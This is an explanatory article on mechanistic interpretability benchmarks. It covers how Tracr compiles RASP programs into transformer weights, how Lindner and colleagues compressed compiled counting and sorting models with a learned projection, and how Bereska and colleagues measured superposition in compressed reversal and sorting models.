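# Making constructed transformers more realistic through compression and program-constrained training

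## Compiled transformers and how they differ from trained ones

A compiled transformer is a neural network of the kind that underlies language models, but its weights come from a compiler instead of training. A person writes a short program, and the compiler translates it into weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Such networks are useful in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which algorithms neural networks have learned. Researchers already know the algorithm inside a compiled transformer, so they can use it to check whether an interpretability method finds the right one. However, compiled transformers look very little like trained ones, and a method that works well on them may work badly on the networks researchers want to understand. Several research groups have tried to narrow this gap. Some compress compiled networks or train ordinary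 ones to implement a known program, and others train networks under constraints that let researchers extract a program from them afterwards.

### Why explanations are hard to score

Nobody knows the correct explanation of how a trained network computes its output, so researchers can't check a proposed explanation against it. For example, a researcher might propose that a language model completes a certain kind of sentence by finding the name that occurs twice and suppressing it. Researchers test such proposals with indirect evidence, often faithfulness scores. To compute one, they keep the parts of the network included in the explanation, replace the signals from all other parts with zeros, averages or values from another input, and measure how well the output is preserved.

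Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that these faithfulness scores can be higher for the wrong explanation. They took pairs of equally large candidate explanations and checked whether the one that better reproduced the intact model's answers on fresh prompts also scored higher. Among candidates from four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks, the worse one scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The check on fresh prompts is itself open to question, since it also involved running the network with replaced signals. But the researchers made similar comparisons on small networks with known mechanisms, and found that a candidate that reproduced much less of the behaviour sometimes scored above the true mechanism, which they could not have established without knowing that mechanism.

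*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists synthetic tasks with known circuits among the possible routes to shared benchmarks, and leaves open whether explanations of this kind have an objective right answer. That is a fair worry for a trained network, but when a network is built from a program, the program supplies the ground truth, meaning the known program or circuit used to score an interpretability method's answer.

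### Transformers and the RASP language

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single symbols. At each token position it holds a vector (a list of numbers) that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers, unless one of them removes it.

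Attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers alternate along the residual stream. An attention layer contains one or more attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns a weight to every position in the sequence, takes the weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP layer uses a small neural network to compute new values at each position from only what the residual stream already holds there.

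*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) turned this division of labour into a small programming language, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input. The programmer starts with two, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds others with two kinds of operation.

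Elementwise operations work at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Applied to a five-letter word, `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Moving information between positions requires a select-aggregate operation, which corresponds roughly to an attention head. `select` checks a yes-or-no condition for every pair of positions and returns a square grid of ones and zeros. For each row of the grid, `aggregate` then averages the values in the columns that contain a one. With the values 10, 20, 30 and a grid whose rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the result is 10, 0, 15. RASP also has `selector_width`, which lets a program count by returning the number of ones in each row.

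The language leaves out whatever a transformer cannot do. For example, it has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues used it to write programs that sort, count how often each token occurs and check whether brackets are balanced. Their tools could calculate how many layers and heads a program needs, but did not produce weights.

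### How Tracr turns a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler from Google DeepMind that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. The compiler first traces the program into a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are finite. It then translates each node separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, many of them plain lookup tables, and select-aggregate operations become attention heads. Finally, it places the blocks in layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on, gives each variable its own region of the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices.

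The residual stream can represent a program variable (a named intermediate value, such as a count) in one of two ways. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each value it can take, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which holds its value.

Tracr accepts slightly less than full RASP. It does not allow arbitrary and/or combinations of selectors, since a single attention head has no natural way to represent them, and it requires a special marker token at the beginning of every input. The marker is needed because a RASP selector may select nothing in some row, whereas the weights in each row of a real attention head always add up to one. When a row selects nothing, Tracr puts the attention on the marker.

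### A compiled program at work

The standard example is `frac_prevs`, a three-line program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The compiled model has four layers. The table shows how it processes the input x, a, c, x.

| Layer | Line of the program | What the layer adds at x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | none | nothing |
| MLP 1 | `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
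| Attention 2 | `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | nothing by itself: this line sets the attention pattern |
| Attention 2 | `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | none | nothing |

MLP 1 marks each position with 1 if it contains an "x" and 0 otherwise. The selector `prevs` picks out, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the attention head averages the marks there. At the third position the marks so far are 1, 0, 0, so the average is 1/3. At the fourth they are 1, 0, 0, 1, so the average is 1/2. Two layers do nothing, because the architecture always starts with an attention layer and pairs each one with an MLP layer, whether or not the program needs them.

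The residual stream of this model has 14 dimensions, and Lindner and colleagues can name each one, so anyone who prints out the numbers can follow the whole calculation by eye. Twelve dimensions hold the input: five for the position, six for the token (a, b, c, x, the beginning marker and a padding token), and one that always contains 1, which the layers use as a constant. The other two are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Before the first layer runs, the vector at the letter "a" has a 1 in the dimensions for "a", for its position and for the constant, and zeros in the other eleven.

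### Circuits, interchange interventions and superposition

A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that carry out a given computation. In the compiled `frac_prevs` model, the circuit consists of MLP 1, the head in Attention 2, and the connections linking them to each other and to the input and output. The two idle layers are not part of the circuit.

When a circuit is already known, a researcher can grade an explanation by counting how many components it labels correctly. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 small networks that implement RASP programs, told them which components formed the circuit, and asked what each component did. For `frac_prevs`, the correct labels are "indicator" for the MLP layer and "aggregator" for the attention head. The best agent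 labelled 79% of components correctly. Khan and colleagues point out that the same score would mean less on a well-known circuit from a real language model, because the agent might remember the published analysis.

An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, while replacing an internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source. For example, running the `frac_prevs` model on x, a, c, x while overwriting `is_x` with its values for a, x, x, x changes the output to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The same swap in the RASP program gives the same output. Such agreement, over many inputs and for each variable, is much better evidence that a network follows a program than agreement of outputs alone.

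*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs correctly, even though AND over two separate variables is an incorrect account of its internals. The network has one internal unit for each input and outputs "true" when the units add up to more than 1. If both inputs are true, the units hold 0.5 and 0.55, and the sum is 1.05. The network gets all four possible inputs right, but each unit also picks up 0.05 from the other unit's input when that input is true. On the base input (true, false), the units hold 0.45 and 0.05. Replacing the second unit's value with the 0.5 it holds on the source input (false, true) should change the output to "true", because both units now stand for "true". But the sum is only 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps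 go wrong like this.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged all five as the points of a pentagon. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. The network can tolerate or filter out this interference as long as the features seldom occur together.

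### What is unrealistic about compiled models

None of this overlap occurs in a Tracr model, which has as many dimensions as its variables need. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) counts the lack of superposition among the main faults of such models as test subjects. It adds that most of the weights and activations (the values computed as the network runs) are zero, and that the task uses only a small portion of the activations. Because of these zeros, a method that only looked for nonzero weights would find the `frac_prevs` circuit, but it would be useless on an ordinarily trained network, whose weights for the same task have a very different distribution.

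Tracr also gives each variable a private subspace in every layer, a set of dimensions that nothing else may use. The dimension for `frac_prevs`, for example, is empty until the third of the model's four layers. This arrangement is usually called a disentangled residual stream. Trained transformers hardly have room for this. Elhage et al. (2021) calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons write their results to that stream. A trained model is therefore likely to pack its variables together and reuse space.

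Tracr's variables also line up with the coordinate axes, so a researcher can find `is_x` by reading a single number. There is little reason to expect training to choose those axes, because the transformer architecture gives them no special role. If the residual stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves identically. Lindner and colleagues note that rotating a compiled model would hide its variables from casual inspection. Each variable would still have its private subspace, though, and they regard compression, which they tried on `frac_prevs`, as the more thorough remedy.

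Attention in a compiled model is close to binary. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1 and unselected positions a score of 0, multiplies the scores by 100, and passes them through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and scales the results to sum to 1. An unselected position therefore gets about 10⁻⁴³ times the weight of a selected one, and all selected positions share the weight equally. Heads in trained models can also give positions intermediate weights. Circuits in language models often make some next tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less, which Lindner and colleagues concede RASP cannot express.

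Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a step in most transformers that rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. Rescaling would disturb any variable, such as `frac_prevs`, whose value is represented by the size of a number. Another difference is that each compiled model performs one task, while a language model performs many with the same weights, so an interpretability method has to separate the circuit being studied from all the others. Gupta and colleagues trained more lifelike networks, but also on one task each, and they acknowledge that such networks have too few features to show superposition.

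Lindner and colleagues advise users of their compiler, Tracr, to treat tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". Failing to recover a three-line program from a network with labelled dimensions suggests a serious problem with a method, but succeeding is only weak evidence that the method works. Even failures need careful interpretation, because a method might rely on something that trained models have and compiled ones lack. For example, some tools are designed to separate overlapping features, which Tracr models don't have.

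### Realistic representations and realistic algorithms

Most of the faults above concern representations, or how a network stores its values. Dense weights, overlapping directions and graded attention could fix them all, but the network could still compute `frac_prevs` exactly as the program prescribes, and a trained network might not use that program. A constructed model has a realistic algorithm if training would have found the same way to solve the task.

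Evidence that human-written programs and learned solutions differ goes back to the first RASP paper. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on eight tasks for which they had also written programs, giving each network the number of layers and heads that the program required. On seven of the eight tasks, the best network exceeded 99.5% accuracy. The network's attention patterns closely resembled the program's for counting how often each token occurs, provided the input began with a marker. They partly resembled the program's for reversing a sequence, although the network seemed to compute the sequence's length in its own way. The patterns did not match on the other tasks.

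The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, yet transformers with only one still averaged 99.0% accuracy. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the whole input, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that they had in effect learned bucket sort, which counts how many times each symbol of a small alphabet occurs and uses the counts to work out which symbol belongs at each place. The RASP program is more general because it works for an alphabet of any size, but the training data did not require this. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed the attention patterns towards the program's, the network learned similar patterns and still sorted with more than 99% accuracy. A transformer can therefore implement the RASP sorting algorithm, but training on the task alone did not produce it.

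A task also usually has more than one sensible algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and inspect the result, and two detect duplicates by counting. Networks that implement any of the six give the right answer at least 96% of the time, and an observer could not tell from the outputs alone which program a network implements.

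Attempts to make constructed transformers more realistic tend to improve either the representations or the way the algorithm arises, but not both. Compressing a compiled model, or training an ordinary transformer to carry its circuit, can make the representations more natural, but a person still chose the algorithm. A transformer trained under constraints that keep it convertible into code learns its own algorithm within those constraints, but they also make its residual stream about as tidy as Tracr's.

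## Compressing compiled counting and sorting programs with one learned projection

Tracr gives every program variable its own dimensions, so a compiled transformer's residual stream is wider than it needs to be. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual streams of two compiled models so that the variables would have to share dimensions, as they probably do in trained networks. One model ran the counting program `frac_prevs`, and the other ran `sort_unique`, which sorts a list of numbers without repeats. Both still gave good answers after compression, but the sorting model stored one of its variables differently. This is a drawback, since compiled models are useful mainly because researchers know how they work.

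### One matrix between the layers and the stream

Call the original width of the residual stream D and the compressed width d. Lindner and colleagues insert a single matrix W, with D rows and d columns, between the stream and everything that uses it. Each row of W is the new d-dimensional vector for one of the old dimensions, such as `is_x` or "the token here is a". The compressed model then processes an input in these steps:

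1. It builds the same D-dimensional input vectors as the compiled model, multiplies them by W and puts the results, now d numbers per token position, in the residual stream.
2. When a layer reads from the stream, the model multiplies those d numbers by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, to get D numbers again.
3. The layer computes its output from these D numbers with exactly the weights that Tracr wrote.
4. The model multiplies this output by W and adds the result to the stream.
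5. After the last layer, it multiplies by Wᵀ once more and reads the answer from the usual dimensions.

Every layer, the input and the output use the same W. Training adjusts only W, so compressing a 14-dimensional stream to six dimensions means learning just 84 numbers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had proposed thinking of a trained network as the compressed form of a larger, hypothetical network in which each feature has its own dimension. In this experiment the larger network exists, and training only has to find the projection to the smaller one.

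The quantity to minimise is the average, over inputs x, of two losses added together with equal weight:

L(W, x) = L_out(W, x) + L_layer(W, x)

The output loss, L_out, compares the final answers of the compressed and compiled models. For a numerical answer, such as a fraction, it is the squared difference. For a categorical answer, such as which number belongs at a given place in a sorted list, it is the cross-entropy, which is small when the compressed model gives the right value a high probability.

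On its own, the output loss would accept any W that led to the right answers by whatever route. The layer loss is there to keep the route the same:

L_layer(W, x) = Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))²

Here hᵢ(x) is the output of layer i in the compiled model, and ĥᵢ(x) is the output of the same layer in the compressed model. The layers keep their original size, so both outputs are D-dimensional vectors and each entry still has a name. The two outputs can differ even though the layer's weights are frozen, because the layer now reads its input through W.

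Lindner and colleagues trained W with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, for 300,000 steps on batches of 256 inputs. The learning rate fell linearly from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ over the first half of training. The optimiser's two momentum parameters were 0.9 and 0.99, and the weight decay was 0.1. Weight decay shrinks the entries of W unless the losses counteract it, so features that the program doesn't need tend to fade out. A run took between one and four hours on two CPU cores. The compiled model supplies the target for every input, so the training data needs no labelling.

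### What happens when features overlap

Writing a vector to the stream and reading it back multiplies it by WWᵀ, a D by D matrix with one row and one column for each original feature. The entry for features i and j is the dot product of their new vectors, which is how much of feature j a layer reads when only feature i is present. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of these vectors, and they determine how strongly each feature is read back.

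The overlap matrix is WWᵀ here because vectors are rows and W is D by d, as in the equations of Lindner and colleagues. In many papers, vectors are columns and W is d by D, so the same matrix is WᵀW. Lindner and colleagues use the label WᵀW on their picture of this matrix, even though their equations use row vectors. In their code repository, they describe the picture as a matrix of dot products between embedding vectors, which is correct under either convention.

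If WWᵀ were the identity matrix, every layer would read exactly what the others had written. But WWᵀ has rank at most d, so it cannot be the identity when d is smaller than D. Some features must therefore be distorted or lost, and training determines which ones.

Representing three features in two dimensions gives a small example of the distortion. If the feature vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, as with (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), the dot product of any two is −1/2.

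| Features written | Vector in the stream | Features read back |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it is recovered at full strength, but each of the other two reads −1/2 instead of 0. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and the absent one reads −1. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, so the layer can't distinguish this input from one with no active features.

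In the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) follows the reading step. It turns 1, −1/2, −1/2 into 1, 0, 0. The second row becomes 1/2, 1/2, 0, which is still wrong but is nonzero only for the right features. This is why overlap causes little error when features are rarely active together. The Tracr compression has no ReLU at this point. Each layer reads through Wᵀ alone, so its input still contains the −1/2s.

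The ReLUs in the MLP layers may discard some of the error, but the MLP weights were written for clean inputs. Attention is more sensitive to error because Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100. If interference lowers the score of one selected position from 1 to 0.95, that position gets e⁻⁵ times the weight of each other selected position, or less than 1% of it. `frac_prevs` needs equal weights on all the tokens so far, so a usable W must keep such errors tiny or make them the same for every selected position, since adding a constant to all the scores in a row doesn't change the softmax output.

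### Counting in six dimensions

For `frac_prevs`, Lindner and colleagues trained W at a range of widths below the original 14, with ten random seeds for each. About six dimensions were enough for the compressed model to do the task essentially as well as the original, and performance got worse below six.

Some of that reduction is possible without making features share dimensions. The program has to recognise the letter "x", but no step needs to tell "a", "b" and "c" apart or recognise the padding token, so those four dimensions can be removed. That leaves at most ten. Only the further reduction to six requires the remaining features to overlap or the model to do without some of them.

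Lindner and colleagues examined the overlap matrix at d = 8, which they could interpret because they knew what every row meant. The three features at the centre of the calculation, the input letter "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly had dimensions of their own. The projection had dropped the other letters. The five position features had overlapping directions, although the program needs them because the selector `prevs` compares positions. This overlap is tolerable for the reason the 120-degree example suggests, which is that a token is in only one position, so no two of these features are active together.

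The vectors for the input letter "x" and `is_x` were an exception because they partly overlapped. Lindner and colleagues attribute this to the two features carrying nearly the same information. The letter is in the stream from the start and MLP 1 adds `is_x` later, after which each is 1 exactly when the other is. This makes their interference predictable. If both vectors have length 1 and their overlap is s, both features read 1 + s at an "x" and 0 elsewhere, and shortening the vectors slightly corrects the excess.

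In preliminary experiments, Lindner and colleagues changed the data to vary how much information two variables shared, and the pattern of overlaps changed too. They say earlier models of superposition do not explain this. The effect would rarely appear in toy networks with independent features, but some redundancy is normal in a program because most of its variables are computed from other variables.

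They also compared the learned projection with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most. At the same width of eight, the learned W kept the features that the task needs, such as `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and discarded unimportant ones, such as the letter "a". PCA did not separate them in this way, because it does not account for how the program uses a feature, and a useless feature may vary more than a useful one. For example, if the four letters are equally likely, the dimension for "a" has a variance of 3/16, or about 0.19, at every position. At the fourth letter, `frac_prevs` is an average of four such values, so its variance is only about 0.05. Selecting by variance alone would therefore favor the letter "a" over the program's output.

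### Checking that the counting program survived

Lindner and colleagues recognised that the compressed model could give good answers without still running the original program. They therefore computed the cosine similarity between each layer's output in the compressed model and the same layer's output in the compiled one. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 if they are at right angles. For `frac_prevs` it was close to 1, and they concluded that the two models were consistent up to differences in vector length.

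For this program, though, cosine similarity is a weaker check than it seems, because the two working layers each write a single number to a single dimension and the frozen weights can't write anywhere else. An output of 0.3 in the `frac_prevs` dimension has a cosine similarity of 1 with an output of 0.5, because the two differ only in length. The low loss is better evidence that the numbers are right, since both losses depend on size.

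Neither measurement rules out a shortcut, because a compressed model can produce the right outputs at every layer and still depend on a connection that isn't in its program. The vectors for the letter "x" and for `is_x` overlap, so Attention 2 picks up some of the letter whenever it reads `is_x`. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.7 of what it reads at an "x" comes from MLP 1 and 0.3 comes directly from the input. The total is 1, the fraction is correct and both layers produce the right outputs. But if an interchange intervention replaces the output of MLP 1 at that position with 0, Attention 2 still reads 0.3, when according to the program it should read 0. Any overlap between the two vectors causes some leak of this kind, and only an intervention would reveal how large it is.

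### Sorting with a different code

For each token, `sort_unique` counts how many tokens in the list are smaller, stores the count as `target_pos`, and moves the token to that position. For the list 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0, 1, so the number 1 goes to position 0, the number 2 to position 1, and the number 3 to position 2.

The compiled model needs two layers to count, because an attention head computes averages, not totals. For each token, the head in Attention 1 attends equally to the beginning marker and the w smaller tokens, reading a value of 1 from the marker and 0 from each of the tokens. The average is 1/(1 + w), or 1/3, 1 and 1/2 in the example. MLP 1 inverts this to recover w and stores it as a categorical variable, `target_pos`. With three positions, a target of 2 becomes the one-hot code 0, 0, 1. In Attention 2, each output position attends to the token whose `target_pos` matches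 its own index and copies that token, and MLP 2 does nothing.

After compression, this model sorted with almost perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled model stayed at around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues looked at the layer outputs individually and traced the error to `target_pos`. The compiled model uses one dimension per position for this variable, but the compressed model used only one of those dimensions, so they inferred that it had switched to a numerical encoding.

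A numerical code is useful in a crowded stream because it needs only one direction, while a one-hot code for ten positions needs ten. Attention 2 can still find its match, but it needs more than `target_pos` to do so. An attention score is a dot product, so if `target_pos` were the only information available, the score would be a linear function of it. A linear function is always highest at one end, so no output position in the middle of the list could select its token.

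However, Attention 1 also leaves 1/(1 + w) in the stream, and a combination of w and 1/(1 + w) can peak in the middle. For example, the score −w − 4/(1 + w) is −4 for w = 0, −3 for w = 1 and about −3.3 for w = 2, so it selects the token that belongs at position 1. A projection that mixes these two variables could therefore make a numerical code work, even with frozen layers. Further experiments would be needed to establish whether training found this solution.

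The layer loss should have discouraged all this, since it compares `target_pos` entry by entry with the original. But it is a penalty rather than a constraint, because training minimises the sum of the two losses. Lindner and colleagues found that the numerical code lowered the output loss and raised the layer loss, evidently by a smaller amount.

The form of the output loss may have contributed. Cross-entropy keeps falling after every answer is right. With two possible answers, the loss is about 0.13 when the correct answer's score is ahead by 2 and about 0.02 when it is ahead by 4, though the model gives the same answer in both cases. Lindner and colleagues observe that categorical tasks push the compressed model towards longer output vectors for this reason, and that the intermediate outputs sometimes change in length too. A sorting model with perfect accuracy can therefore still reduce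 its total loss by moving further from the compiled model. Giving the layer loss more weight would discourage this but not rule it out.

Lindner and colleagues call this outcome both a setback and an opportunity. Training a single matrix produced a more efficient way to store a variable than the compiler's own. Trained networks presumably learn such encodings all the time, so this is a step towards realism. But if compression can change the computation even in such a restricted setup, a compressed model is not guaranteed to be faithful to its source program, and the compiler becomes much less useful as a source of ground truth.

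The change in encoding makes the compressed model harder to use as a test of interpretability methods. A method that reported that the network stores the target position as a number would appear to be correct, but would be scored as wrong against the compiled model's one-hot labels. A method that reported ten separate position features would be scored as correct, even though the compressed network no longer has them. (Whether a program with a re-encoded variable is still the same program depends on how strictly one defines a match.) Testers can inspect the compressed model and correct the labels, as Lindner and colleagues did for `target_pos`, but the labels then depend on somebody's interpretation of a trained network, which compiled models were meant to make unnecessary.

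### Looser forms of compression

Lindner and colleagues shared one matrix across the whole model for simplicity. They mention three alternatives: using a different projection at each layer, using separate matrices for writing and reading, and training other weights along with W. Each would let the compressed model do more and might make it more realistic, but would enforce the original computation less strictly.

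With a shared W, a feature has the same direction in every layer, even in layers that don't use it. A separate projection for each layer would make it easier to reuse that space, but only within limits. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so later layers would still have to decode what earlier layers wrote using different projections.

When reading uses the transpose of the writing matrix, feature i leaks into feature j as much as j leaks into i. Separate matrices for writing and reading would remove this symmetry. A layer could then read `is_x` along a direction at right angles to the vector for the letter "x" and pick up none of the letter, even if the vectors for `is_x` and "x" overlapped. This extra freedom could make the model more faithful in this respect, but the losses would not require training to use it that way. The limit on rank would also still apply, so removing one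 leak might create another.

Unfreezing the layers would bring the model closest to an ordinary trained transformer, but it would remove the strongest guarantee. While the weights are frozen, the head in Attention 2 of the sorting model contains a comparison between target positions and indices, however distorted its inputs. If training could change those weights, the head could learn to do something else. Weiss and colleagues found that small transformers trained to sort tend to learn a different algorithm from the one in the RASP program. In an unfrozen compressed model, only the layer loss would encourage the model to keep the program's algorithm, and in `sort_unique` that loss already failed to preserve the encoding of one variable.

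The results so far do not show how steep this trade-off is, because Lindner and colleagues tested only the most restrictive setting, on two short programs. They also did not add the method to their compiler. Their repository shows the overlap matrix for `frac_prevs` but not the code used to learn it, so other researchers who want compressed models have to write the training procedure themselves.

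### What a linear projection leaves unchanged

Gupta and colleagues, who built the InterpBench collection of test networks, object instead that compressing the stream with a linear map does not change the model's structure. They argue that components that are completely zero in the Tracr model remain in the compressed one.

Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one, so absorbing W into the neighbouring layers gives an ordinary transformer with a d-dimensional stream. The D by D matrix that moves information in an attention head, which Lindner and colleagues call W_OV, becomes the d by d matrix WᵀW_OV W. If the head does something, the new matrix will usually have few zeros, which is an improvement on Tracr. But if W_OV is zero, the new matrix is zero for any W. In the compressed `frac_prevs` model, Attention 1 and MLP 2 are still empty, and the model has the same number of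 heads and MLP neurons as before.

How much this matters depends on what a method is looking for. Compression hardly makes the test more realistic for the many interpretability methods that search for circuits, which have to decide which heads and MLP layers take part in a computation. Such a method could still find the `frac_prevs` circuit by discarding every component that outputs only zeros. In a trained network, components outside the circuit usually compute something, and the method has to establish that it is irrelevant to the task.

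Compression considerably changes the problem for other methods, which look for variables in the residual stream. In the compressed model, `is_x` lies along an unknown direction that partly overlaps with another feature's. Lindner and colleagues suggest trying to undo the compression with dictionary learning, a family of techniques that try to recover a large set of features from fewer dimensions. They also hope that researchers will eventually be able to predict which features of a given program will overlap. Both projects need compression to produce real superposition, and there is some doubt that it does. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) compressed models for reversing and sorting lists and did not find more features than the dimensions could hold without interference.

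## Measuring superposition in compressed sorting and reversal programs

Many dimensions in a compiled transformer are redundant, so compression can remove them before any features have to share dimensions. To test whether further compression produces superposition, Bereska and colleagues compressed Tracr models that reverse or sort short lists and estimated how many features each compressed residual stream held.

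### Counting effective features

Lindner and colleagues could look for overlaps directly because they knew what every row of their matrix meant. Bereska and colleagues wanted a measure that would also work on networks with unknown features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x′ = W_dec z

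Here x is the original vector, z gives how strongly each dictionary direction is active, and x′ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the strength of the second penalty. A direction therefore becomes active only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty on its activity.

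After training the autoencoder, the researchers run many inputs through it, add up the activity of each direction and divide by the total activity of all directions. This gives each direction a share pᵢ, and the shares sum to 1. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(H(p)), where H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the activity is spread. If n directions have equal shares of the activity, F is n. The superposition ratio is F/N, where N is the number of dimensions in the layer.

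For example, suppose four directions have shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then H is about 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94, and F is about 2.56. In a layer with four dimensions, the ratio is 0.64. In a layer with two dimensions, the ratio is 1.28, which counts as superposition because it is above 1.

F only approximates the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, although Bereska and colleagues describe it as that number. If the four features in the example vary independently and the layer has three dimensions, the ratio is 0.85, but some of the features must interfere because four directions in three dimensions cannot all be at right angles. Features can overlap even when the ratio is below 1 because F gives little weight to weak or rare features.

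### Checking the measure on toy models

Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which overlaps are visible. They trained 100 of these models, each compressing 20 features into five neurons, and varied the probability that a feature was zero from 0.1% to 99.9%. They calculated reference values of the ratio from the weights, then estimated it from 10,000 activation vectors per model, using an autoencoder with 40 directions. The estimates correlated with the reference values at 0.94. A simpler measure based on the size of the weights worked on the toy models but failed on the autoencoders' weights, where it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of between 1 and 4.

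Another worry was that a larger dictionary might always find more features by splitting existing ones. The researchers tested this on networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained to detect whether a selected group of bits contained an odd number of ones. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off when λ was 0.1 or more but kept growing when λ was 0.01. The features disappeared when λ was 10.

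The absolute count therefore depends on the settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. The high correlation does not remove this problem, because a measure that always gave half the true ratio would still correlate perfectly with it. This matters for the Tracr models because the question is whether the ratio exceeds 1.

### Reversal and sorting in fewer dimensions

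The compiled programs worked on lists of up to five numbers, each between 1 and 5. Bereska and colleagues mostly followed Lindner and colleagues' compression method, which trains a projection to a narrower stream, but they added a ReLU after the step that reads from the stream. If x is the original vector, the layers receive ReLU(WᵀWx) instead of WᵀWx.

This change makes the experiment a fairer test. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a linear network never showed superposition. It kept as many of the most important features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. A network stored extra features only when it had a ReLU at the output and the features were sparse.

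Bereska and colleagues also weighted the loss for matching the internal activations 100 times as heavily as the loss for matching the answers. Lindner and colleagues had weighted the two equally and reported that other weightings gave similar results. For comparison, Bereska and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with the same architecture from scratch. They measured the activations after the last MLP layer with autoencoders that had 100 directions and a λ of 0.1.

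The compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, a ratio of about 0.3 features per dimension. As the stream narrowed towards 12 dimensions, the ratio rose to 1. Below that, the number of effective features fell in step with the number of dimensions, and performance worsened until the model stopped working. The sorting model behaved the same way, with about 10 effective features. The transformers trained from scratch also had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting.

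Bereska and colleagues had hoped to use these models to check their measure at many levels of superposition. The ratio never went above 1, so they instead took the results as indirect evidence that the measure detects real limits on capacity. The collapse in performance is the more convincing part of this evidence because it does not depend on the autoencoder.

### Sparsity and mutually exclusive features

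Bereska and colleagues suggest that superposition was probably missing because algorithmic tasks keep too many features active. Superposition works only if features are seldom active together, but a program that reverses a list uses the same variables on every input, so interference would be constant. They call the experiment preliminary.

If a toy network has five independent features and each is absent 90% of the time, at most one is active on 92% of inputs. But in a compiled program, every categorical variable has a value at every token, so the residual stream always contains several active features.

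However, the values of a single variable, such as a token's position, are never active together. Four such values can share two dimensions if their vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). When the first value is active, reading the stream through Wᵀ gives 1, −1, 0, 0, and the ReLU turns this into 1, 0, 0, 0. The other three values come back just as accurately. If all four were equally common and the autoencoder found them, F would be 4 and the ratio would be 2. So the compression method used by Bereska and colleagues allows superposition without error, even for a variable that is active at every token. A general lack of sparsity therefore cannot fully explain why their models never reached superposition.

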